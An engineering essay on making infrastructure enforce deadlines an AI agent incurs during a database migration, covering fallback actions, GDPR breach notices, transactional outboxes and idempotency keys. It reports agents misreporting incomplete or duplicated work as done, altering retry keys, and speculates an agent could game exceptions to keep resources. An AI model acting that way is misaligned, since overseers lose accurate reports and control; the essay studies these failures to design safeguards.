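Many obligations have the form "if A happens, B must happen". Hublet and colleagues note that such a rule is enforceable only if A is suppressable, meaning the enforcing system can prevent it, or B is causable, meaning the system can make it happen. A designer may therefore find that the system can cause B, that it can only suppress A, or that it can do neither and so cannot enforce the rule.

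If B is causable, the infrastructure can perform it. This is the result a designer wants, and it covers O1.

If only A is suppressable, the infrastructure can refuse the action that would create the obligation. Suppose the credential service had no revocation command and only the security officer could revoke a credential, by hand. The gateway would have to decide whether to grant the agent's request for a credential before anyone knows whether the officer will revoke it in time. To guarantee O1, it would have to refuse every request, so the migration could not take place.

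Refusal does much less harm when the rule concerns something that has already happened. Article 7(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires an organisation that relies on a person's consent to be able to demonstrate that consent. An enforcer cannot make someone consent, but it can block the processing when the system cannot demonstrate earlier consent. Whether the system can do so is known at the time of the request, so the enforcer blocks only processing that would break the rule.

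If the infrastructure can neither prevent A nor perform B, it can only monitor and report. WhyEnf's case study includes a rule that an organisation must eventually use any personal data it collects. The enforcer there can stop the system from using data, but it can neither stop the collection nor make the system use the data, so WhyEnf cannot enforce the rule.

Applied to the migration, the test gives these results:

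| | Can the infrastructure prevent the trigger? | Can it perform the act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Yes, the gateway can refuse the credential | Yes | Perform |
| O2 | Yes, the gateway can refuse to open the port | Yes | Perform |
| O3 | Yes, the gateway can refuse the rental | Yes, for each machine whose ID it has | Perform |
| O4 | Yes, the gateway can refuse maintenance mode | It can end maintenance mode but cannot make orders succeed | Perform the switch, watch the test order |
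| O5 | No, it only detects lost orders | It can send a notice but cannot make it arrive | Perform the sending, watch the delivery |
| O6 | No, it only detects the failure | No | Watch |

The designer should apply the test to the evidence as well as to the act, as O4 and O5 show. The infrastructure can switch off maintenance mode at 06:00, but the test order that O4 requires as evidence will still fail if the new database is broken. Similarly, a customer's mail server may reject the notice for O5. The gateway could prevent O6 from arising by refusing to start the migration, but then the shop would keep its old database.

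When a rule fails the test, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić suggest trying the smallest change first. The designer can extend what the enforcer can observe, suppress or cause, for example by adding a revocation command to the credential service. If that is impossible, the designer can reword the rule and, if that fails too, redefine the events it uses. Rewording O5 from "each customer receives the notice" to "the mail service accepts the notice for each customer" would bring it closer to what the infrastructure can guarantee, but the shop would promise its customers less.

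The software tool WhyEnf can do part of this checking by examining a rule's structure before the system runs. It can also suggest which events a designer would have to make suppressable or causable. Enforceability is undecidable in this logic, which means no program can give the right answer for every rule. The tools therefore accept only rules written in certain forms that they can enforce. A rejection may mean that the obligation is unenforceable, or only that the designer has written it in an unsuitable form.

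### Acting only when necessary

An enforcer is sound if every trace complies after the enforcer's corrections. One that revoked every credential a second after it was issued would be sound, because O1 would always be met, but no agent could complete a migration under it. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) calls soundness a relatively weak requirement because it doesn't limit how much the enforcer changes. The paper adds a second requirement, transparency. In WhyEnf's setting, a transparent enforcer leaves a trace unaltered if it would have complied anyway.

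The enforcer waits until 03:30 in the trace of O1 to preserve transparency. Until then the agent might still revoke the credential itself, and an earlier command could interrupt its work unnecessarily. The ten-minute margin gives up a little transparency, which most designers should accept. For example, an enforcer set to 110 minutes will revoke a credential that the agent would have revoked at minute 115.

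Hublet and colleagues prove that only safety properties can have a transparent enforcer, so an obligation without a deadline cannot be enforced transparently. If O3 said only that the agent must release the machines eventually, any release by the infrastructure might be unnecessary, because the agent might still have released them itself.

### When two obligations conflict

Obligations that pass the test individually may fail it together. For example, to protect a three-hour copy from O2's fallback, the operations team might add a rule that nobody may close the firewall port during copying. After two hours, O2 requires the infrastructure to close the port, but the new rule forbids it. If the infrastructure cannot stop the copying, no command will satisfy both.

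WhyEnf would reject this pair before the migration began. It requires each kind of event to have a single role across all the rules, so the enforcer may cause port closures or suppress them, but not both. This check is stricter than necessary, because it would also reject a rule against closing the port in the first ten minutes, which never clashes with O2. Hublet and colleagues list a more refined check as future work.

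If a longer deadline for O2 is unacceptable, the designer can make the copying suppressable. The infrastructure can then satisfy both rules by stopping the copying and then closing the port. The formal test doesn't cover whether satisfying both rules is worth interrupting a copy.

One fallback can also make another necessary. If a company requires whoever releases a machine to delete its access key too, releasing the four machines at 07:00 creates four more duties. WhyEnf handles this by checking the rules again after each command it plans, until they require nothing further. This process would never end under, for example, a rule that event A with number 1 requires A with number 2, which requires A with number 3, and so on. EnfGuard's checker excludes such rules. A designer could create a slower version of the same loop by having the scheduler take a new administrator credential for each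 revocation, because each new credential would need revoking too.

### What the existing tools achieve

Most of the evidence on these tools comes from data protection, where the law sets many duties with deadlines. Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on seven rules based on the GDPR, using a real system's log of 5,630 events over 515 days. The tool could enforce six of the seven without manual rewriting, five of them transparently. The sixth, which requires the organisation to eventually delete the data it collects, needed a time limit that the law does not specify.

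WhyEnf's speed was tested by replaying the log faster and faster. It kept up on all six rules at 400,000 times the original speed, or about 51 events per second, and its slowest response took 96 milliseconds. On the rule requiring deletion within 30 days, which has the same form as O1, it handled about 600 events per second, and its slowest response took 19 milliseconds. The test was run without access to the original system, so it shows how quickly WhyEnf issues commands but not whether a real database would have carried them out.

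EnfGuard supported all 39 rules in a set of six benchmarks, compared with 17 for WhyEnf, and ran 1.5 to 30 times faster than WhyEnf on the GDPR rules. It processed 1,000 to 14,000 events per second on simpler rules that required few commands, and 20 to 200 on rules that required frequent commands or frequent calculations over many events. One of the 39 rules was too demanding to enforce in real time. None of the logs came from AI agents. Some were synthetic, and others came from sources such as a job-application system and a mobile-data study. Still, an overnight migration with six obligations would probably produce far fewer events than these tools can handle, so a dangerous delay is more likely to come from the credential service or the network.

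Translating duties into formulas may be harder than enforcing the formulas quickly. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić converted 966 existing formulas about the GDPR into temporal logic, examined those for seven articles and found many errors. The formula for Article 7(1), which legal experts had helped to validate, covered only cases in which consent and processing happened at the same moment, but people normally consent beforehand. The corrected formula passed WhyEnf's check, provided that the enforcer could suppress processing. Their own study is preliminary and involved no legal experts. A tool can perfectly enforce a wrong formula, so a designer working on the migration should test O1's formula on a few invented traces, including one in which the agent takes two credentials and revokes only one.

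Recent work extends proactive enforcement to acts that become due when a changing quantity reaches a limit, rather than at a set time. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car with a faulty cruise controller that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. The enforcer models how speed and distance change between ticks. At 9 seconds it suppresses a command to accelerate, and at about 10.67 seconds, when the controller has issued no new command, it inserts a command to slow down. A designer could treat the rent in O3 similarly, by having the infrastructure project the charges for the four machines and release the machines before the total exceeds a budget, even if that means releasing them before 07:00.

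## Deciding which obligations need the agent's judgment

The infrastructure can release the four rented machines at 07:00 whether or not the agent is still running. But if the agent moved the shop's order history onto those machines to convert it to a new format, deleted the originals to save space, and then crashed, the release would erase the only copy. A designer therefore has to ask both whether the infrastructure can perform an act and whether the act will be right when the deadline arrives.

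### Five questions

Five questions help a designer find obligations with this problem:

1. Can software detect the trigger? Issuing a credential leaves an entry in a log, but a customer losing patience with the shop does not.
2. Does the record contain the act's parameters, or can software read them from a log? The fallback for O1 needs the credential's ID, which the gateway stores.
3. Is the act right in every state that may hold at the deadline? The designer can imagine an engineer who sees the whole system at that moment, and ask whether she would ever want to stop the fallback.
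4. Does discharge depend on the quality of some content? Closing a port involves no content, but an explanation can be wrong or useless.
5. Must someone weigh competing interests at the deadline? For example, someone may have to choose between losing sales and risking corrupted orders.

A fixed action is enough if the first three answers are yes and the last two are no. Otherwise, someone may have to use judgment, though often for only part of the obligation.

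| | Can software detect the trigger? | Are the parameters available? | Is the act right in every state? | Does the quality of content matter? | Are there interests to weigh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1: revoke the credential | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| O2: close the port | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| O3: release the machines | Yes | Yes | No, they may hold the only good copy of the data | No | Yes, the rent against the value of the data |
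| O4: reopen the shop | Yes | Yes | No, the database behind the shop may be inconsistent | No | Sometimes, lost sales against wrong orders |
| O5: tell customers | Yes | Yes, if the list of orders survives | No, the missing orders may be recoverable | Yes | Yes, for example over refunds |
| O6: explain and advise | Yes | Only the recipient | No, the right advice depends on the cause | Yes | Yes, the delay against another night's closure |

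O1 and O2 pass even though their fallbacks may interrupt the agent's copying. The security officer can issue a new credential or reopen the port, so the shop loses little more than time. The designer also weighed the interests in advance and decided that an exposed customer database is worse than a lost night's work.

O4 depends on which copy of the data is consistent. Reopening the shop at 06:00 is safe if its traffic goes to the intact old database or to a complete new one. If traffic goes to a half-copied database, the shop would take orders from customers whose records are missing. The agent may also have damaged the old database while converting it, in which case neither copy is safe.

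O5 and O6 require someone to explain what happened. A script can detect that order 4711 is missing from the new database, but it can't tell the customer whether the shop took the payment, why the order vanished or whether it will still arrive.

### Splitting an obligation

Most obligations that fail the questions contain a part that would pass them. The designer can therefore split such an obligation in two. The infrastructure performs a fixed minimum at the deadline, and the rest waits for someone to decide. The minimum has to be right in all circumstances, and it must leave the later decision open.

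| | Fixed minimum | Judged remainder |
|---|---|---|
| O3 | Stop the machines and keep their disks | Decide whether anyone needs the data, then delete the disks |
| O4 | Reopen if checks confirm a consistent database, otherwise keep the shop closed | Choose or repair a database |
| O5 | Tell each customer that the shop is looking into their order | Explain what happened and offer a remedy |
| O6 | Send the logs to the engineering lead | Explain the failure and advise whether to retry |

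With O3, stopping the machines usually ends most of the charges and preserves the data. This puts the machines in a holding state, a safe temporary condition in which a system can wait for a decision. The designer has to test this with the actual provider, because some cloud machines have local disks that lose their contents when the machine stops. Stored disks also cost money, so the rest of the obligation needs its own deadline.

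For O5, the prepared notice should contain only statements that software has checked. It can include "We cannot find order 4711 in our new system" if the comparison script has just searched for the order. It should not include "Your order has been lost", because an engineer may still recover it. A promise to write again by 17:00 creates another obligation, and the infrastructure should open a record for it when the notice goes out.

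The minimum and the remainder need separate records. If O5 has only one record, the scheduler may mark the obligation fulfilled when the mail service delivers the prepared notice, and the customers may never get an explanation.

### The GDPR's 72-hour breach notice

Data-protection law contains a split of this kind. According to Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, Article 33 of the GDPR requires an organisation to notify the regulator of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. The UK version, reproduced in Fieldfisher's *Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*, has the same deadline and exception.

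The migration could trigger this duty. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, published a draft reporting form in June 2026. EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) counts the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as an "availability breach", and a customer's order is personal data.

Much of the notice can be a fixed minimum, because the law lets an organisation supply information in phases. If an organisation marks its first notice "incomplete" on the EDPB's form, it can answer "to be determined" for the cause and the number of people affected, and can state that it needs more information to assess the risk. Infrastructure could fill in the shop's contact details, the time it detected the missing orders and a count of the affected customers. Prepared text could cover the compulsory descriptions,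 for example by stating that the assessment has not finished. This would be close to what companies already do. A lawyer at White & Case (2026) expects first reports to stay "very high-level of necessity", with details to follow once the company has investigated.

Parts of the form are hard to automate. The sender must classify the breach as one of confidentiality, integrity or availability, with no option to mark the classification "to be determined". The missing orders suggest a breach of availability, but somebody may also have read customer records through the open port, and finding out takes an investigation. The sender must also give the name and function of the person reporting the breach, so somebody has to agree in advance to automatic notices being sent in their name.

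Someone has to assess the risk to customers to decide whether the shop owes a notice at all. A recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires an organisation that does not notify to be able to demonstrate that a risk is unlikely. This suggests that the shop should notify if nobody has assessed the risk. The designer can build the same default into the infrastructure, so that it files an incomplete notice at hour 68 unless the shop's data protection officer has recorded a reasoned finding that a risk is unlikely. If the officer does so later, the shop can withdraw the notice, and the EDPB's form gives "no risk after initial assessment" as an example of a reason. An unnecessary notice draws the regulator's attention and takes up staff time, but the shop can recover from it more easily than from a missed deadline.

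Helbing points out that the shop has to document the breach in either case. The infrastructure can store the facts automatically, including the times and the missing order numbers, and the officer can assess the breach's effects.

A change in the law could make this fallback a poor choice. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a position that would require notice only if a breach is likely to result in a high risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. The change was not yet law in late November, when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. Under the Council's text, automatic filing would produce many unnecessary notices,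 so a better fallback would be to call the officer well before the deadline.

### How far rules fixed in advance can reach

Lawyers have long debated when to decide things in advance. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, with a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. He argues that they differ in when someone works out what the law requires. The lawmaker does most of this before people act if the law is a rule, while a court does much of it afterwards if the law is a standard. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards tend to take more work to apply. The more often a situation comes up, the stronger the case for writing a rule.

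A registered fallback resembles a rule, while "do whatever is appropriate at the deadline" resembles a standard. Suppose that writing and testing the fallback for O1 takes ten hours, and that asking the security officer to decide takes 15 minutes per credential. The fallback makes up for the ten hours after 40 credentials, which a busy company might issue in a week. Failed migrations that need explaining are rarer, and each one is different, so there is less to gain from settling O6 in advance.

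The calculation also has to include the cost of mistakes. Suppose one migration in 1,000 leaves the only good copy of the data on a rented machine, and losing it would cost the shop €500,000. Automatic release then costs €500 per migration on average, probably far more than a few hours' rent. If the fallback instead stops the machines and keeps their disks, it avoids nearly all of that cost and is still a fixed rule.

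In Kaplow's analysis, courts can apply a standard months after the event. But someone has to make decisions about an obligation before its deadline or while the system is in a holding state. Judgment that would be practical in a court may therefore be unavailable for an obligation due at 06:00.

Economists who study contracts explain why nobody can settle everything in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to the goals that designers give AI systems. An ideal contract would specify what follows from every action in every possible state of the world, but real contracts fall well short. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

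Several of their reasons for such gaps apply to fallback actions:

- People cannot think of every contingency. The designer who wrote O3 may never have imagined that the agent would delete the originals.
- Thinking of contingencies and writing them down takes effort, and for a rare obligation the effort may not be worthwhile.
- Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify, such as whether the explanation in O6 is usable.
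- The parties expect better information later, so they leave a gap on purpose for a better-informed third party to fill.

The designer leaves a gap on purpose where obligations are left to judgment. The designer registers the fallback before the migration begins, but at 07:00 an engineer can look at what the machines contain. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that leaving such a gap can be the best choice even when a complete contract is feasible.

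They also argue that incomplete contracts work among people because law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. If a hurricane destroys a farmer's crop, the farmer can expect most people to see that the agreement never covered that case. A scheduler can't supply such terms and will release the machines exactly as the record instructs. An omission that would do little harm in a contract between people can therefore do serious harm in a fallback.

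The comparison is limited because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write about reward functions, the formulas that define success for a learning system. A reward function must cover everything the system might do, while a fallback covers one act at one deadline. Their argument makes it likely that some fallbacks will run in situations their designers never foresaw, but it is no reason to doubt a narrow, reversible act such as revoking a credential.

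### Can enough exceptions replace judgment?

One reply is that a designer can keep adding exceptions until the fallback handles every case that matters. Kaplow's article gives this some support, because he treats complexity as separate from the choice between rules and standards, so a rule can be as detailed as its author likes.

Engineers have built systems on this idea. The "unless" rules that Feng and colleagues check belong to a family called SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, turned nine of them into software that directs a care robot for patients with diabetes. One rule applies at mealtimes. If the patient isn't ready, the robot reminds them to eat, with these exceptions:

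- If the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes them within five minutes, and otherwise alerts a nurse.
- If the patient is in REM sleep, the robot lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
- If the patient is at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, the robot alerts a nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues ran 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the software selected the expected action in all of them. The command arrived an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, so speed is no obstacle to using rules with exceptions.

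The results provide less evidence about whether the rules are right, because De Sanctis and colleagues derived the expected actions from the rules themselves, so the tests could not reveal a missing exception. They interviewed domain experts, who suggested changes and an additional rule, but the researchers acknowledge that the final set may still miss ethically relevant situations. The prototype on the real robot also doesn't yet implement time limits, such as the five minutes for waking a patient.

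An exception can also be present and fail to apply. In the software's published logic, each exception takes effect only if all the exceptions before it also hold. If a patient is awake and at risk of low blood sugar, the condition "asleep" is false, so the software never reaches the exception about blood sugar. The robot reminds the patient to eat and doesn't alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately for another rule, so that the robot encourages a patient before suspending a training session, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. A designer who copies the format could easily overlook the effect. Suppose O4 became:

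```
IF it is 06:00 and the shop is closed
  THEN reopen the shop
UNLESS traffic goes to an incomplete new database
  IN WHICH CASE send traffic to the old database and reopen
UNLESS the old database has changed since copying began
  IN WHICH CASE keep the shop closed and call an engineer
```

If the agent crashes after deleting the order history from the old database but before switching traffic, the condition about the new database is false, so the software skips the last exception and reopens the shop on a damaged database.

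The EDPB's draft form contains similar errors. One field is for explaining why a notice is late, but its printed condition makes it appear only before the 72 hours have run out. Another is for describing the consequences of an availability breach, but it appears only if the sender has reported an integrity breach. A person filling in the form would probably notice both errors, but software that followed the printed conditions would not detect them.

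Some exceptions still require judgment about whether their condition is met. One of the robot's rules lets a patient have different food, still within the diet, if the patient is "particularly distressed". The 750 tests supplied as an input whether the patient was distressed. Article 33's exception for breaches that are unlikely to result in a risk also requires judgment. Two exceptions can also conflict. In an example from Feng and colleagues, protecting a patient's privacy requires closed curtains, but a claustrophobic patient insists on keeping them open. Their tool can find such a conflict before the robot runs, but people have to decide which interest matters more.

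An agent can also exploit exceptions. If the infrastructure never releases a machine that holds unique data, an agent can keep a machine by putting unique data on it.

Exceptions are still useful because each one reduces the number of cases that need a decision, but a list of exceptions covers only the dangers someone has thought of. For O4, a list of safe states works better. The infrastructure reopens the shop if traffic goes to the old database and its contents match a snapshot from before the migration, or if traffic goes to the new database and every table matches the original. In any other state, it keeps the shop closed and calls an engineer. This rule covers situations nobody imagined, as long as the comparisons would detect them, but it will keep the shop closed unnecessarily on some mornings.

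The same approach would be wrong for O1. If the infrastructure revoked the credential only after a series of checks, a failed check would leave full access to the customer data in place. The infrastructure should default to the action that would be easier to repair if it were wrong, so in an unrecognised state it should revoke the credential but keep the shop closed.

### When the agent's judgment is worse than a rule

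Leaving an obligation to an agent's judgment assumes that the agent will judge well, and a language model may not, particularly after a failure. Gao and colleagues' agents tended to stop at a visible sign of success, and those that Smyth and colleagues tested often gave misleading accounts of incomplete work. After a failure, tools may also no longer respond, and the agent may still hold the mistaken assumption that caused the failure. If it deleted the order history because it believed a backup existed, it may rely on the same belief when deciding whether to release the machines.

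This evidence is indirect, because it concerns unfinished work and inaccurate reports, not decisions made during a recovery. Experiments that compare model-led recovery with fixed procedures are a better test. But the objection is sound in principle, because judgment is useful only if it does better than the available rule. Suppose a fixed rule for O4 wrongly reopens the shop on one night in 50, while a model that examines the databases decides wrongly on one night in 20. If the mistakes are equally harmful, the shop should use the rule, even though it doesn't account for unusual nights.

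The objection is much weaker when a fixed action can do irreversible damage. Automatically releasing the machines is a bad fallback for O3, however poorly the agent judges, because stopping them and keeping the disks is an option that costs little. Poor judgment is a reason to run the fixed minimum first and to limit what the decider can do afterwards. For O4, the infrastructure might offer three choices: reopen on the old database, reopen on the new one, or stay closed. It could also refuse to reopen on a database that fails the comparison. A model could still choose badly, but it couldn't take any other action, such as merging the two databases by hand at 05:55.

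### Who should decide

When an obligation needs judgment, a different agent or an engineer may be able to decide in place of the agent that incurred it. The designer can ask what information the original agent has that the others lack. While it is running, it may know things that appear in no log, such as why it moved the order history. After the crash at 03:10, that information is gone unless the infrastructure saved it. A restarted agent that reads the saved log knows about as much as a different agent or an engineer who reads it.

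The migration should therefore leave a record that someone unfamiliar with it could use. The gateway can log every tool call, and the designer can instruct the agent to note facts that the calls don't show, such as "the order history now exists only on machine 3". The agent may forget to write the note or get it wrong, so whoever decides should check it against the disks.

For O6, the agent would be explaining its own failure, which is a good reason to prefer another decider. A second agent could quickly read thousands of log entries and draft an explanation, and the engineering lead could check the draft against the entries it cites. If the second agent uses the same model, it may repeat the first one's mistake, so the lead shouldn't treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

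Some decisions belong to a person because that person or their organisation is accountable for them. The shop manager is responsible for weighing lost sales against the risk of wrong orders, and the GDPR places the duty to notify on the organisation, even if software prepares the notice. An agent can still collect the facts and recommend a choice. The manager can also delegate part of the decision in advance, for example by letting an agent reopen the shop with an intact old database but not with a repaired one.

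The deadline limits who is available to decide. An engineer may be asleep at 06:00, but a second agent can start within seconds. If waiting does little harm, as with the stopped machines, the infrastructure can hold the question until someone arrives at work. If waiting does significant harm, as with a closed shop, the designer needs to either delegate the decision or provide an escalation route that wakes somebody up.

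Splitting an obligation can also change who should decide. The original record for O3 let the owner of the cloud budget grant a waiver, which made sense when the only question was whether to keep renting the machines. Once they have stopped, the remaining question is whether their disks hold data that exists nowhere else. The budget owner probably can't answer that, so the new record should name an engineer who can inspect the disks.

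## Recording the action and its follow-up together

An engineer can decide what to do with a stopped machine only if the infrastructure has a record of it. Creating an obligation and recording it are usually separate steps, so a crash between them can leave no record.

### The dual-write problem

Suppose the comparison script finds that order 4711 is missing from the new database. The script marks the order as missing in the shop's operations database, then sends a message asking the mail service to notify the customer. If the script crashes between these two steps, the customer is never notified, because the next run skips orders that are already marked.

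Sending the message before marking the order risks the opposite error. If the database then rejects the change, the customer gets a notice about an order that no engineer knows to look for. AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern* calls this a dual write, because one operation has to write to two systems. In AWS's example, a payment service processes the payment for a flight even though the flight database never stored the booking. Confluent, a data-streaming company, points out that even a single program that updates a database and sends an email has the same problem.

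A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect either all together or not at all. Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* explains that sending the message in the middle of a transaction doesn't help, because the transaction may still fail afterwards. The two-phase commit protocol can make several systems commit together, but the database or the messaging system may not support it.

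### The transactional outbox

The transactional outbox avoids the problem by turning the message into a row in the same database. For order 4711 it works like this:

1. The script opens a transaction in the operations database.
2. Within the transaction, it marks the order as missing and adds a row to a table called the outbox. The row holds a unique ID, the content of the message and the status "pending".
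3. The script commits the transaction, which makes both changes permanent at once.
4. A separate program, the relay, reads the pending row and sends the message to the mail service's queue.
5. When the queue confirms receipt, the relay changes the row's status to "sent".

A crash can happen at any point in this sequence:

| When the crash happens | What the database holds | What happens after a restart |
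|---|---|---|
| Before the script commits | No mark and no outbox row | The script finds the missing order again |
| After the commit, before the relay reads the row | The mark and a pending row | The relay sends the message |
| After the relay reads the row, before it sends | The mark and a pending row | The relay sends the message |
| After the relay sends, before it updates the row | The mark and a pending row | The relay sends the message a second time |
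| After the relay updates the row | The mark and a sent row | Nothing more needs sending |

As freeCodeCamp's *How to Fix the Dual Write Problem in Node.js* notes, the outbox pattern relies only on the database's existing guarantee that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all. But the outbox doesn't restart the script or the relay when they stop, so the operator still needs software that does.

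The same technique works for obligations that are due later. If maintenance mode is a setting in the operations database, the gateway can switch it on and open the O4 record in one transaction, with 06:00 as the deadline. The shop then can't be in maintenance mode without a record that someone has to reopen it.

Richardson warns that a developer may forget to write the outbox row. The designer can guard against this by having one database function both mark an order as missing and write the outbox row, and by denying programs any other way to mark orders as missing.

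### Duplicates and idempotency keys

The relay in the table sends a message twice if it crashes after sending the message but before marking the row as sent. Marking the row first would prevent this, but a crash before sending would then lose the message. Designers usually accept the duplicates. This is called at-least-once delivery, since every message arrives but some may arrive more than once.

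Whether a duplicate does harm depends on how the designer words the action. "Release machine M3" is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, whereas "release one machine" would release another machine each time. Richardson's *Pattern: Idempotent Consumer* gives the example of a message that an account has been debited. A program that subtracts the amount each time the message arrives will calculate the wrong balance if the message is duplicated.

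An idempotency key makes such acts safe to repeat. The sender attaches a unique ID to the intended act and reuses it for every attempt, and the receiver ignores any request whose key it has already processed. For O5 the key could be `4711-first-notice`. The full explanation that follows needs its own key, or the mail service would discard it as a duplicate. The receiver has to store the key in the same transaction as the effect, or it has a dual write of its own.

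Receivers can't keep keys forever. If the mail service deletes them after a day and the relay has been down for two days, a repeated notice will look new. Decodable's *Revisiting the Outbox Pattern* (2024) recommends numbering messages by their position in the sender's database log, so the receiver only has to store the highest number it has processed. This works only if messages arrive in order and none goes missing.

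In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured how much keys help when agents do the retrying. Nine models carried out tasks such as billing customers and opening tickets on simulated services, which injected faults into their requests. When a service did the work but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the act in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the network delivered one request twice, the act happened twice in 74% of episodes. The agent saw no error in those cases, so only a key sent with the original request could have helped. When Li made every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

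All the remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The gateway should therefore generate the key itself, one for each intended action, and replace any key the agent supplies. The agents' reports don't help to find duplicates afterwards, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate.

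### Polling the outbox or reading the log

A relay can find new rows by polling (querying the outbox at regular intervals) or by following the transaction log, where the database records each change.

Polling every 10 seconds delays a message by 5 seconds on average, and polling more often puts more load on the database. Reading the log instead usually gets a change from the Postgres database to the Kafka messaging system in less than a tenth of a second, according to Decodable.

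Polling can also get the order wrong, or miss a row, when several programs write to the outbox at once. Suppose one transaction takes row number 41 and another takes 42, but the second commits first. A relay that fetches only rows above the highest number it has read will send row 42 and never send row 41. A relay that fetches all pending rows will find row 41, but only after sending row 42. Timestamps and sequence numbers therefore don't preserve the order when transactions overlap, although AWS's guide says that they preserve it. A relay that reads the log receives changes in commit order.

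arc42's *Transactional Outbox* notes that reading the log ties the relay to one database's replication protocol. Richardson's *Pattern: Transaction log tailing* says duplicates are tricky to avoid with this approach, so receivers still need keys to detect them.

For the migration, polling for pending rows is probably the better choice. A delay of 10 seconds hardly matters when deadlines are hours away, and the query can select only the rows that are due. A row appears in the log when a program writes it, so a log-reading relay would need a separate timer to hold O4 until 06:00. The sequence of notices does matter for O5, because a customer should not read "we have found your order" before "we cannot find your order". The relay can prevent this by sending each notice about an order only after it has sent the earlier ones.

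### Tools that share no transaction with the gateway

The outbox requires the change and the follow-up to be in one database, which most of an agent's tools don't allow. The credential service in O1 keeps its own data, which the gateway can't include in a transaction. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, acknowledges the same limit: an effect on the world and the record of its result remain two operations. An engine that replays recorded steps after a crash also has this limit.

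The gateway can still control the order of the two operations, so it opens the O1 record before it requests the credential. A crash between the two steps can then leave a record for a credential that doesn't exist, which the scheduler will try to revoke. In the opposite order, a crash could leave a working credential that nothing will revoke. An unnecessary revocation does almost no harm, so the rule is to register the follow-up before acting.

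Databases follow a similar rule, called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (2026) explains that a database logs a description of each transaction before changing the stored data, so that it can redo or undo the change after a crash. *LogAct* points out that an agent's actions have no predefined undo, so recovery software could not work out what to do from a log entry containing only "requested a credential". The gateway's record has to name the follow-up as well.

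The record also has to survive the crash. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes software that logs each call with side effects before the tool starts. However, the software hands the entry to the operating system without forcing it onto the disk, so a power cut could erase it. For O1, the gateway should wait until the disk confirms the write before sending the request.

After a crash, the recovery software has to work out how far the gateway got. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes three cases:

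- No record exists, so the gateway never sent the request.
- A record exists, and the system can establish that sending had not begun. The software can abandon the record.
- Sending may have begun, so the outcome is unknown.

In *Agent libOS*, neither a timeout nor the death of a process ever counts as evidence that the action did not happen.

The outcome of the action may be unknown, so when the follow-up falls due, the infrastructure should check whether the action took place. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes a program that pays an invoice, receives no reply and issues a refund to be safe. If the payment never went through, the refund gives money away. The paper recommends a refund operation that itself looks for the original payment and does nothing if there was none. Revoking a credential that doesn't exist is harmless, so O1 needs the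 check mainly to put the record in the right state.

A check made too early can still mislead. Suppose the gateway requests the fourth machine, gets no reply and sees only three machines in the provider's inventory. The request may have failed, or it may still be waiting in the provider's queue. If the gateway sends the request again and both requests succeed, the shop rents five machines. Li proves that checking alone can't prevent this without a known limit on how long a request can remain in progress. Until the delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result as if it had failed, so a program that always retries failed requests will sometimes retry a delayed one.

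In Li's tests, the six strongest models created duplicates in 56% of episodes with delayed requests. Waiting before the check worked well when the delay was short and predictable. With a delay of 90 seconds, a policy of waiting 120 seconds got 99% of episodes right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a one-hour wait got only 84% right. The figures depend on the delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails for requests that take longer than the wait.

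An idempotency key solves the problem if the cloud provider accepts one, because the provider then treats both requests as a single request. Otherwise, the gateway can attach the same label to both requests and have the fallback for O3 act on every machine with that label, including the unexpected fifth machine.

### O1 when the reply never arrives

If the reply with the credential's ID never arrives, the gateway has only its own reference, which is enough for a revocation only if the service knows the credential by it too. Suppose the service lets the gateway choose the credential's name, and the gateway crashes just after the service has created the credential:

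| Time | What happens | The O1 record for `migration-17` |
|---|---|---|
| 01:30:00 | The gateway chooses the name `migration-17` and stores the record | Pending, with revocation set for 03:20 |
| 01:30:01 | The gateway requests a credential under that name | Pending |
| 01:30:02 | The service creates the credential, and the gateway crashes before the reply arrives | Pending |
| 01:31 | The gateway restarts, finds no reply on record and orders the service to revoke `migration-17` | Pending |
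| 01:32 | The gateway opens a separate record and requests a new credential, `migration-18`, for the agent | Pending |
| 03:20 | The scheduler orders the revocation again, and the service confirms that no credential with that name is valid | Fulfilled |

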